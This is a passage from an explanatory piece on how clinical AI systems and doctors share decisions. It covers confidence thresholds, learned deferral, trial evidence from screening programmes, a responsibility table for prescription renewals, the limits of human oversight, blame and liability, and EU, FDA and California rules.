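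This still takes a lot of testing in medicine, because the error limits are so low. To show with 95% confidence that the AI errs in fewer than 0.5% of the cases in a band of scores, a practice needs about 600 cases from that band with no errors, twice as many as for a 1% limit. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in AI models that read medical images and text, criticizes official guidance because it now calls for a probability that researchers can't yet supply.

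### Learning when the doctor does better

A single threshold on the AI's score doesn't account for how the doctor's accuracy varies from case to case. The AI and the doctor may both misread a blurred scan, but the doctor might easily recognize an unusual brand name that confuses the AI. *Learned deferral* uses a second model, trained on past cases, to predict whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right.

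*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known medical example, CoDoC, which was developed at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC works with a diagnostic AI that the hospital can't modify. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. From these it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they are right more often.

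The estimates need smoothing because cancers are rare. One tuning set held 12,169 mammograms but only 243 cancers. With so few, many cut-offs would have fitted the past cases equally well, and some would have failed on new patients. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, which makes the choice of cut-off much less arbitrary. But it uses only the score, so it treats two images with the same score alike even if a radiologist would find one much easier to read.

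Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. They compared it with normal practice, in which two radiologists read each image and a further opinion may settle disagreements. At one setting, CoDoC raised specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) from 96.1% to 96.9% without reducing sensitivity. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false alarms, although these specificities imply about a fifth. At another setting, CoDoC raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0% without reducing specificity. It cut the radiologists' workload by 66%.

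In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false alarms on chest X-rays by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI products. For the other two, no rule for deferring to a doctor based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement. A hospital therefore has to check that its own AI and doctors make different mistakes, and that the score helps distinguish the AI's mistakes from the doctors'.

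This evidence is *retrospective*, meaning researchers ran the system on old cases with known outcomes. Radiologists did not work with CoDoC or use it in any woman's care, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as "hypothetical". A *prospective* study follows new patients as they arrive, including those with poor images or unusual requests that an archive may leave out. A *randomised* trial also assigns patients to one workflow or the other by chance, so that a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the workflow.

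The model in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) can leave an image to the AI, send it to a clinician with the AI's opinion, or send it without. The added choice of whether to show the opinion is useful because wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate, so *h(x)* depends on what they see. The paper claims to be the first test of learned deferral on real medical data with real human readings, since the field usually simulates the human. That claim must rest on a narrow definition of learned deferral, because CoDoC's tests already used radiologists' own past decisions.

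### Laboratory results that no technologist checks

Hospital laboratories used written rules to divide their cases this way long before modern AI. In *autoverification*, software releases a blood result if it passes every check and otherwise holds it for a technologist.

Suppose a laboratory measures the potassium of the patient on ramipril. The software checks that the analyser passed its quality controls that day, that the result is within set limits, and that it hasn't changed too much since the last test. It also checks for haemolysis, in which red blood cells burst in the sample and leak potassium, making the reading too high. If the result is 4.4 and last month's was 4.2, the software sends it straight to the practice. If the result is 6.7, the software holds it, and a technologist may inspect the sample, repeat the test or phone the doctor.

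The software determines only whether the result is fit to release. The doctor who ordered the test still receives the result and decides what to do, so they may notice a wrong release if they read it in time.

A laboratory can list every rule and test each one on invented results before using it. A learned confidence score has no such list of rules to test. The laboratory can also compare the rules with its technologists' past decisions about its own patients. But rules catch only the problems that someone has thought of. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's label on a tube, the result may be normal, and comparing it with the labeled patient's last result will expose the mistake only if the two patients' levels differ enough.

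### Retinal photographs

The retinal screening system IDx-DR decides which people with diabetes should see an eye specialist, without a specialist first looking at their photographs. If it finds no disease that needs referral, the patient returns for the next routine screening, typically a year later. If it finds disease that does, a specialist examines the patient. If the image is too poor to judge, the patient is photographed again, and sees a specialist if that also fails.

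*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the main prospective trial, of 900 people with diabetes. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency authorised it in 2018. The trial measured how accurately the system detected disease, but didn't randomise patients to test whether using it preserved more of their sight.

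At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had disease that needed referral, the device would refer about 87 of them, along with 84 healthy people. The other 829 or so would go home without a specialist examining their eyes, and about 13 of them, or 1.5%, would have the disease. That would be too many if people usually lost their sight after a year's delay. Diabetic eye disease often progresses slowly enough for the next screening to find it in time, so *q* is fairly high, but only for patients who come back.

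How the device handles poor images matters as much as its accuracy. Cataracts blur photographs and are common in older people with diabetes, so patients whose images can't be judged differ from the rest. If the device counted their images as normal, these patients would be sent away without having been properly examined. Referring them takes specialists' time, but it means the workflow treats their cases as uncertain.

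### Normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend much of their time confirming that images are normal. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, depending on the study, so normal images are obvious candidates for an AI to clear alone.

Jia and colleagues describe one such arrangement, which Smith and colleagues proposed in 2023 after studying an algorithm's performance on GP-requested X-rays in NHS hospitals. The AI reports an image by itself only if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. All other images go to the hospital's usual radiologists, including those the AI classifies as abnormal with high confidence.

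Under this one-sided design, an AI error reaches the patient unchecked only when the AI wrongly calls an image normal. If it wrongly flags an image, a radiologist spends time on it unnecessarily, but a person still checks the result. Jia and colleagues object that the design gives radiologists no help with the abnormal images, where the AI might point out something they had missed.

How safely an AI can clear X-rays as normal depends on how common disease is among the patients. Suppose an AI clears 40% of normal images and mistakenly clears 2% of abnormal ones. If 1% of patients have disease, about one in 2,000 of the cleared images is abnormal. If 20% do, it is about one in 80. The same software with the same threshold could therefore be safe in a screening programme but unsafe in a chest clinic. Studies in real hospitals can reveal this difference better than a test on a selected archive.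 Researchers would need to compare patient outcomes with and without the AI to learn whether faster reports help patients.

### One radiologist or two for a mammogram

The evidence is stronger for breast screening. In an early proposal by Leibig and colleagues, also described by Jia and colleagues, an AI reported the mammograms it classified as normal with high confidence and left the rest to radiologists. It warned radiologists if they cleared an image in which it had detected a lesion with high confidence. In a retrospective analysis, this arrangement improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists.

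The MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, gave the AI less authority. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. The AI therefore decided alone how many radiologists would read each mammogram, but at least one read every mammogram.

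Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because a workflow that misses more cancers at screening should lead to more interval cancers later.

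| Result | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates of cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, that analysis also found that AI support cut the reading workload by 44.2%.

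The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the result narrowly met the trial's preset standard, which counted an increase of less than 20% as no worse. None of the three published analyses measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused harm. Some of the extra cancers found may be of that kind.

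MASAI tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks on the images and how much harm, if any, came from removing a reader. It also gives no direct evidence for removing both readers, since a radiologist still looked at even the lowest-risk images.

In the Spanish trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI alone classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its help. With this workflow, about two-thirds of the examinations no longer needed a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial was prospective but not randomised. All 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed by both the AI-supported workflow and ordinary double reading, so the researchers could compare the two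 on the same women.

The workload fell by 63.6% and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the workflow also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, and didn't meet the trial's standard for being no worse on recalls. Both increases occurred with ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both rates stayed about the same and the workload still fell by 65.5%. An image the AI cleared couldn't lead to a recall in that workflow, so the extra recalls came from images that radiologists had read with the AI's help.

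A low AI score doesn't rule out cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found retrospectively that a newer version of one commercial AI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% for the older version. Only 44.5% of interval cancers got the top score, and the newer version did no better on those. Most interval cancers leave no visible sign at the earlier screen, so a radiologist would not necessarily have found the others. Still, a model can improve on the cancers radiologists already find without improving on the ones they miss.

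High accuracy also gives little reassurance. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. A program that declared every image normal would therefore be more than 99% accurate but miss every cancer. Before a hospital lets an AI clear images alone, it needs to know how many of the women with cancer the AI would clear.

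### Criteria other than confidence

Each of these arrangements sorts cases mainly by assessing the result itself, using the AI or rules. Jia and colleagues think this is too narrow. They object that CoDoC can let an AI settle a case because the AI is confident, even if a person ought to make the decision, such as a diagnosis of cancer.

They propose sending each case down one of three routes: the AI alone, the clinician alone, or the clinician with the AI's opinion. Developers and clinicians would choose the route together from six considerations:

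- the type of task, including the exact input and the patients for whom the AI is suitable
- the patient's history, symptoms and other results
- how much harm a wrong answer would do
- the AI's confidence
- the situations in which the AI is known to fail
- the situations in which people are known to fail

One example is COBIx, an AI that examines tissue samples from the large bowel. These make up about 10% of the tissue that laboratories receive, and 30% to 40% of them are normal. Software first sends a pathologist any slides that are out of focus, contain too little tissue or come from another part of the gut. COBIx then classifies each remaining slide as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. Its cut-offs are strict, so it classifies a whole slide as abnormal if even a small area suggests cancer.

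If COBIx classifies a slide as normal with high confidence, its report stands only if the bowel also looked normal to the doctor during the endoscopy, a camera inspection. Otherwise, the slide goes to a pathologist. Slides from patients who have had a transplant also go to a pathologist, because COBIx hasn't learned to recognise a rare complication called graft-versus-host disease. Pathologists review confident abnormal findings with the AI's help. They also review every uncertain slide, and can ask for the AI's prediction.

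The endoscopy check is the cleverest part of the proposal because it uses information that COBIx doesn't have. If COBIx misses a cancer because the slide is unusual, the growth may still have been obvious on camera. The check is weaker for conditions that both COBIx and the camera can miss. Microscopic colitis, which causes persistent watery diarrhoea, usually leaves the bowel looking normal on camera, so doctors take samples to look for it under a microscope. A workflow based on this proposal would also need a rule that sends samples from patients with such symptoms to a pathologist.

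Jia and colleagues did not test the complete workflow, although COBIx itself has been through a retrospective study. They don't report how many samples would take each route, how many abnormal ones would never reach a pathologist, or how much time the laboratory would save. They call for research that follows patients over time and checks that no demographic group does worse. They also state that regulators have approved no medical AI for autonomous use, which overlooks IDx-DR. One of Jia's colleagues, David Snead, co-founded and holds shares in the pathology company Histofy.

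They consider image analysis and laboratory work more suitable for delegation than intensive care, where a patient's condition changes quickly. Prescription renewal falls in between. A practice could send a ramipril request to a doctor whenever the last potassium test is more than a year old, the patient has left hospital in the past month, or the record contains a document that the AI couldn't read. The 1.5% threshold would apply only to the remaining requests.

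### Errors that the threshold lets through

A threshold can catch an error only if the AI rates its output as uncertain. An AI may misread "5 mg" as "50 mg" with high confidence, and the renewal will then go out with a low-risk score. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a randomised trial in which patients at an outpatient service talked to an audio chatbot, and a nurse stepped in whenever the software detected uncertainty. Researchers later identified 40 responses that were uncertain or potentially harmful, six of which the software had failed to flag.

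That is a detection rate of 85%, though with only 40 responses the true rate could be between about 71% and 93%. Patients rated their satisfaction at 3.91 with the chatbot and nurse together and 3.39 with a nurse alone, and the ratings for factual accuracy and safety didn't differ significantly, so the arrangement may well have been worthwhile. But making the trigger more sensitive wouldn't necessarily have caught the six, because a response that the software rates as certain stays below any reasonable threshold. It would help to have people check a random sample of confident cases and to add fixed limits that don't depend on confidence. For example, a rule that blocks any tenfold change of dose would stop the 50 mg tablets.

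An AI can also be overconfident on inputs unlike those it learned from. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past images from five NHS services, where it found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. The study then ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold, which they could do before any patient depended on the AI.

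Every hospital could take the same precaution with its own scanners and patients. Software can also check inputs before the AI sees them, as COBIx's does for blurred slides. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on cases they classify correctly, so a low confidence score is some warning of an unfamiliar input. But if one laboratory changes its report format so that the same entries mean something else, the AI could still score the new reports as confidently as familiar ones.

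Missing information is harder to deal with. When the summary leaves out the scanned letter with the dangerous potassium result, the AI may be confident that renewal is safe and still be perfectly calibrated, because renewal is safe for most patients whose records look like this one. Nothing in the input distinguishes the patient whose letter is missing, so a better score can't help. The practice has to bring in another source, such as a direct feed from the hospital laboratory, or ask the patient whether anyone has tested their blood recently.

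Handing over a case can also cause errors. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that an AI had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the abstention to mean that there was nothing to find. Under Chow's rule, sending the case raised *h(x)*, so a threshold based on the doctor's ordinary error rate would send too many cases. A message such as "no potassium result since March" might do less harm than "the AI is unsure", because the doctor would know what to look for. The practice would have to test this, since a specific message could also make her focus on potassium when the problem lies elsewhere.

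### The cases left for the doctor

If the AI handles the easy renewals, the doctor is left with the harder ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. The operator then needs more skill than before but gets less practice.

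The share of work saved is also smaller than the share of cases the AI decides. Suppose a routine renewal takes a minute and an uncertain one takes four. An AI that decides the 800 routine requests out of 1,000 removes 80% of the cases but only half of the work. Jia and colleagues warn against confusing cases with work. A practice that cut its doctors' hours by 80% would leave them only 40% of the time they need for the uncertain requests, and *h(x)* would rise on those requests.

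Even the easy cases may need more attention than planned. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, describes an AI that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After its introduction, clinicians' score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 43 to 57. By contrast, AI tools that wrote notes from conversations lowered such scores by 24 to 40 points. The extra burden therefore seems to come from particular kinds of work, such as watching for alerts. A practice can avoid some of it by not asking its doctors to monitor the cases the AI decides alone.

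A doctor who sees only difficult cases may also lose her sense of what is normal. Jia and colleagues worry that trainees would have too few simple cases to learn from, and that clinicians might come to expect disease and overdiagnose it. A trainee who hasn't read a few hundred normal bowel samples will struggle to say what is wrong with an abnormal one.

However, sending the doctor only the uncertain cases may make her more alert. People who search for rare errors tend to miss them, and she would see problems several times a day. In the example, the AI would have been wrong on 16 of the 200 cases that reach her, or 8%, compared with 2% of all the renewals.

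The practice can also send the doctor a random 5% of the AI's 800 renewals without showing her the AI's answers. This gives her back 40 routine cases and lets the practice compare her decisions with the AI's. By the figures above, it raises the average loss from 5.6 to about 5.9 units per case. Trainees could also work through old renewals at no risk to patients, although someone would have to find time to review their answers with them.

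## Who is responsible for each step

A practice that has worked out which renewals need a doctor may write only "clinician reviews" in its procedures. That entry doesn't specify which clinician reviews them, what she can see, how long she has, or whether she can stop the AI or only change one prescription. Under a fuller entry for ramipril, the duty doctor would check every proposed renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. She would see the latest potassium result and a list of the documents the AI left out, and would have three minutes per request. She could shorten the supply, refuse it or phone the patient, and could switch off the AI for the whole practice without asking anyone.

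### A responsibility table for the renewal

The table below assigns the six steps to people at an imaginary practice, following the loss rule's allocation. The duty doctor handles the day's requests. The prescribing lead, another doctor, approved the AI's settings and has time set aside to look after the system. The practice also has a pharmacist, a manager and receptionists.

| Step | Who decides | Who reviews | Who may override | Who may halt the AI | Who monitors performance | Who answers to the patient |
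|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The AI | Nobody | Receptionist | Duty doctor or manager | Manager | Manager |
| 2. Retrieval of records | The AI | Pharmacist, on a sample after release | Duty doctor | Duty doctor or pharmacist | Prescribing lead | Prescribing lead |
| 3. Screening questions | The AI proposes | Duty doctor, before release, except for low-risk medicines | Duty doctor | Duty doctor or pharmacist | Prescribing lead | Duty doctor; prescribing lead for low-risk medicines |
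| 4. Renewing a moisturising cream | The AI | Nobody | Pharmacist | Duty doctor or pharmacist | Prescribing lead | Prescribing lead |
| 4. Renewing ramipril, or refusing any request | The AI proposes | Duty doctor, before release | Duty doctor | Duty doctor or pharmacist | Prescribing lead | Duty doctor |
| 4. Escalated case | Duty doctor | Nobody | Prescribing lead | Duty doctor or pharmacist | Prescribing lead | Duty doctor |
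| 5. Transmission | The AI | Nobody | Pharmacist, until the medicine is dispensed | Duty doctor or pharmacist | Manager | Manager |
| 6. Follow-up | The AI | Pharmacist, weekly, after release | Pharmacist | Duty doctor or pharmacist | Prescribing lead | Pharmacist |

Overriding the AI changes one case, while halting it stops it for every patient. If the AI starts misreading a laboratory's new report format, a duty doctor who can only override has to correct the same error in each case, and the renewals that the AI decides alone keep going out.

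The last column separates the doctor's own judgement from the AI's work. If a patient is harmed because the summary left out a letter, the duty doctor will have signed the renewal, but the prescribing lead will have chosen to let the AI write summaries that nobody checks individually. The lead can also find out why the letter was missing and which other patients' summaries have the same problem.

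Filling in such a table can show where nobody is responsible. Suppose a temporary doctor approves two weeks of ramipril and orders a potassium test. The patient has the test on time, and the result is 6.1, high enough that he should stop the tablets. The laboratory sends the result to the doctor's inbox, but she has left the practice. She had assumed the AI's follow-up would pick up an abnormal result, but it only checks whether patients have had their tests. The pharmacist goes through the weekly list of overdue patients, which doesn't include this man because he had his test. The doctor and the pharmacist could each reasonably think someone else had read the result.

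The table above has this gap too, because its last row covers tests that patients miss but not results that come back. It needs another row assigning the duty doctor to read every result on the day it arrives, whoever ordered the test.

### What a reviewer needs

Someone whose name is in the table may still be unable to do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this only under four conditions:

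- *causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the risk, her options and what each would do
- *self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it through, which takes attention and a clear head
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight

In their account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. They warn against using this as a definition of legal responsibility.

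Suppose the duty doctor has 40 minutes to clear her last 60 renewals, or 40 seconds each. She can refuse any of them, but each refusal takes a written reason and a phone call. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so she has causal power over the individual case. She would lose it if a rejected renewal went back to the AI and came out unchanged, because refusing would then be what they call a pseudo-option.

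Her epistemic access is much worse, because in 40 seconds she can read the summary but can't open the letters behind it. Her self-control is also doubtful, because this is her ninth hour at work. The paper's example is a job supervising self-driving vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

The reviewer means well, but the practice wants her both to protect patients and to empty the queue, and these goals conflict. Paperwork makes this worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may approve an output she doubts if she can't justify her doubt in writing.

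On this account, the doctor isn't morally responsible for an error she couldn't have seen in 40 seconds. Whoever set the staffing knew the numbers and could have changed them. This may excuse her too easily, because at twenty past five she knew she couldn't do the work safely and could have said so. Whether she had a real chance to say so depends on the practice, which could, for example, let her leave requests until morning unless the patient is about to run out.

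The four conditions are based on argument, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides a little evidence from an experiment in which people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. This result is about how responsible people feel, and doesn't show that a reviewer with more choice catches more errors.

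*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, relates the same conditions to job design. It concludes that designers can't stop a reviewer from having bad intentions, but that satisfying work may make good intentions more likely. At the practice, that would favour giving the doctor some cases to decide from scratch rather than a whole afternoon of approvals.

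### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the operator closest to an accident for the failure of a system that she only partly controlled. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a *moral crumple zone* a person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

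One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the system gave the crew, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them.

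Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under that standard, if the handover fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

The supplier of a renewal system could use the same defence. If its documents require a doctor to check every summary, the supplier could argue that the system worked as promised even when a summary omitted a letter, and that the doctor was responsible for any failure. TPP likewise described its faulty heart-risk calculator as an advisory tool.

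Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her cases can't show how often this happens, and she accepts that the operators made real mistakes. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. The harm also came to light slowly, so investigators had already found the software fault by the time the public heard about it. Errors in prescription renewal tend to surface slowly too, which might protect the doctor from blame. But unlike the technicians, the doctor has signed a statement that she checked.

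### Whether oversight rules excuse weak systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that, according to most research, people can't reliably do what these policies expect. An agency can then adopt a poor algorithm by relying on a safeguard that doesn't work, and when something goes wrong, the blame moves from the leaders who bought the system to the staff who use it.

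Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a face-recognition system falsely matched him. The police chief blamed careless detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

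The reasoning can be circular, as in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a computer-generated risk score at sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have passed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to do so.

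His general claim is too strong for medicine. Medical reviewers catch some AI errors, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers when they worked with AI. But a narrower version of the argument about false comfort holds. If nobody has measured what share of the AI's errors the duty doctor catches, the practice has no grounds for saying that her review makes an otherwise unacceptable AI safe.

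Green would keep people in the process. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm, and to use it only after public review and approval. For decisions that need little discretion, he would let a trustworthy algorithm do most of the deciding, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. The loss rule leads to the same conclusion when a reviewer adds more errors than she removes.

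### What a named person can do for the patient

The main reply to both critics is that a patient needs somebody to appeal to. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold a machine to account in ways that serve justice. A patient can ask a named doctor for her reasons, and a regulator can question the doctor or stop her from practising. Knowing this, she may also check more carefully.

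A woman with epilepsy learns that the practice has refused her tablets because the AI confused two medicines and the duty doctor approved the refusal. She phones, the doctor reviews the decision, and the pharmacy has the prescription within the hour. In this case, having a named doctor responsible for the decision helps the patient a lot, because she can reach someone who can correct the mistake.

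The other patient, whose summary left out a dangerous potassium result, needs the prescribing lead, who can read the system's logs and change its settings. The duty doctor can apologise to him, but she doesn't know why the letter was missing and can't search for other affected patients or repair the software. Naming her as responsible gives him someone to blame but very little redress.

So the reply is a good reason to name someone who can change things afterwards, but it doesn't show that this person must also have approved each case. Green uses "human oversight" only for judgement at the moment of a decision, so his criticism doesn't apply to appeals. A practice could let the AI renew moisturising creams alone and still give patients the name of the person responsible for those renewals. But a right of appeal helps only patients who know that something is wrong. The man on ramipril felt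 well, so he had no reason to complain until the harm was done.

### What four sets of rules require

Lawmakers and regulators have protected different steps. None of the four rules below sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

| Rule | What it covers | What it reserves to a person | Does it test the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | No clinical decision, but someone must be able to override and stop the system | It requires effective oversight without saying how to measure it |
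| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | The decision itself, or a human review on request where an exception applies | No |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Software that advises American health professionals | Nothing directly | It looks at the software's purpose and design, not at how many errors professionals catch |
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers and health plans | Denying or changing a request on grounds of medical necessity | It calls for a clinician to review the record, with no count of errors |

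Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. A duty doctor using such a system should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard that output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

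Sterz and colleagues, who worked from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, find the list uneven because some items are concrete, such as a stop button, and others are vague, such as understanding the system's limits. Courts will have to decide what "effective" means. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input. The potassium letter was missing from the input, so a doctor could understand everything Article 14 lists and still renew the ramipril.

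These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI that recommends whether to renew a prescription would probably count as a medical device in the EU, so the later date would apply to it.

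The original dates were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the Omnibus clarifies a grace period for existing systems. A renewal AI sold before August 2028 may therefore stay outside Article 14 for longer, unless its design changes significantly.

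Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision to refuse someone epilepsy tablets would very probably qualify. The right has exceptions, including explicit consent, and the rules are stricter for health data. A patient who consents can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. The UK has its own version, which Parliament relaxed in 2025 for decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records.

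A doctor's click may not be enough to stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. The EU court's ruling on credit scores suggests that an AI's output can itself be the decision if the person who receives it relies on it heavily. Green reports that European and British guidance goes further and treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That is a poor test, because a careful doctor should nearly always agree with a very accurate AI. A practice could also pass the test by having the doctor reject renewals at random.

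In the United States, the FDA's guidance settles which advisory software it regulates as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, contains non-binding recommendations on how to read the law. Software for health professionals falls outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from a test or sensor.
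2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she needn't rely primarily on the software.

A tool that advises the duty doctor on ramipril could meet all four criteria if it showed her the potassium result and the rule it had applied. A tool that renewed ramipril on its own would fail the fourth, because no professional would review the decision. A tool that fails a criterion falls under FDA's device rules, but it can still be legal. Under those rules, the agency authorised the retinal system IDx-DR to work without a specialist.

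The FDA changed its reading of the last two criteria in 2026. The consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* finds that the agency now more explicitly permits software to offer a single recommendation. A single answer suits busy doctors, but it also anchors the reviewer. According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA now addresses automation bias under the fourth criterion. An article in the National Law Review explains that the agency also considers there how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. It is unclear whether a routine decision counts as urgent because the queue leaves the doctor 40 seconds to make it.

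The fourth criterion is useful, but a summary can show its sources and still omit a letter. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to let the doctor do, so a developer can meet it without showing that doctors look at the sources.

California's rule is the narrowest of the four and the clearest about who decides. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), a health plan's ordinary staff may approve a request, such as a doctor's request that the plan pay for an expensive drug. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The responsibility table treats approvals and denials in much the same way.

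The law took effect on 1 January 2025 and requires the supervising clinician to have reviewed the patient's medical history, according to OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) lists further duties for insurers that use AI, including non-discrimination, transparency and auditability. An auditor could therefore look for clinicians who approve denials by reflex. But the law covers insurers' decisions about what to pay for, so it doesn't govern a practice that refuses a renewal.

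### Who may have to pay

A patient who comes to harm may sue the doctor, the practice or hospital, and the developer. Details differ between countries, but the claim against a doctor is usually negligence, meaning that her care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and caused the harm. A doctor who approved 60 renewals without reading them would struggle to defend herself. If she read the summary carefully and the AI had left out the letter, the case would depend on whether a competent doctor would have opened the full record. Courts have not settled how far a doctor may rely on an AI's summary, or when she is negligent for overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right.

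Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of their employees. A patient can also sue over how a hospital organised the work, for instance if it gave the doctor 40 seconds per request. This second kind of claim matters more when the AI decides alone, because software isn't an employee and there may be no careless person for whom the hospital is liable. The patient would have to show that the hospital was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the AI, and there is little case law on what careful testing of a clinical AI involves.

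The developer's liability depends partly on whether a doctor reviews the case. American makers of drugs and devices can often defend themselves by showing that they adequately warned the doctor. That defence looks weaker when no doctor sees the case, but courts have yet to decide how it applies to AI that acts alone. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, which matters because a patient suing over a defective product often doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

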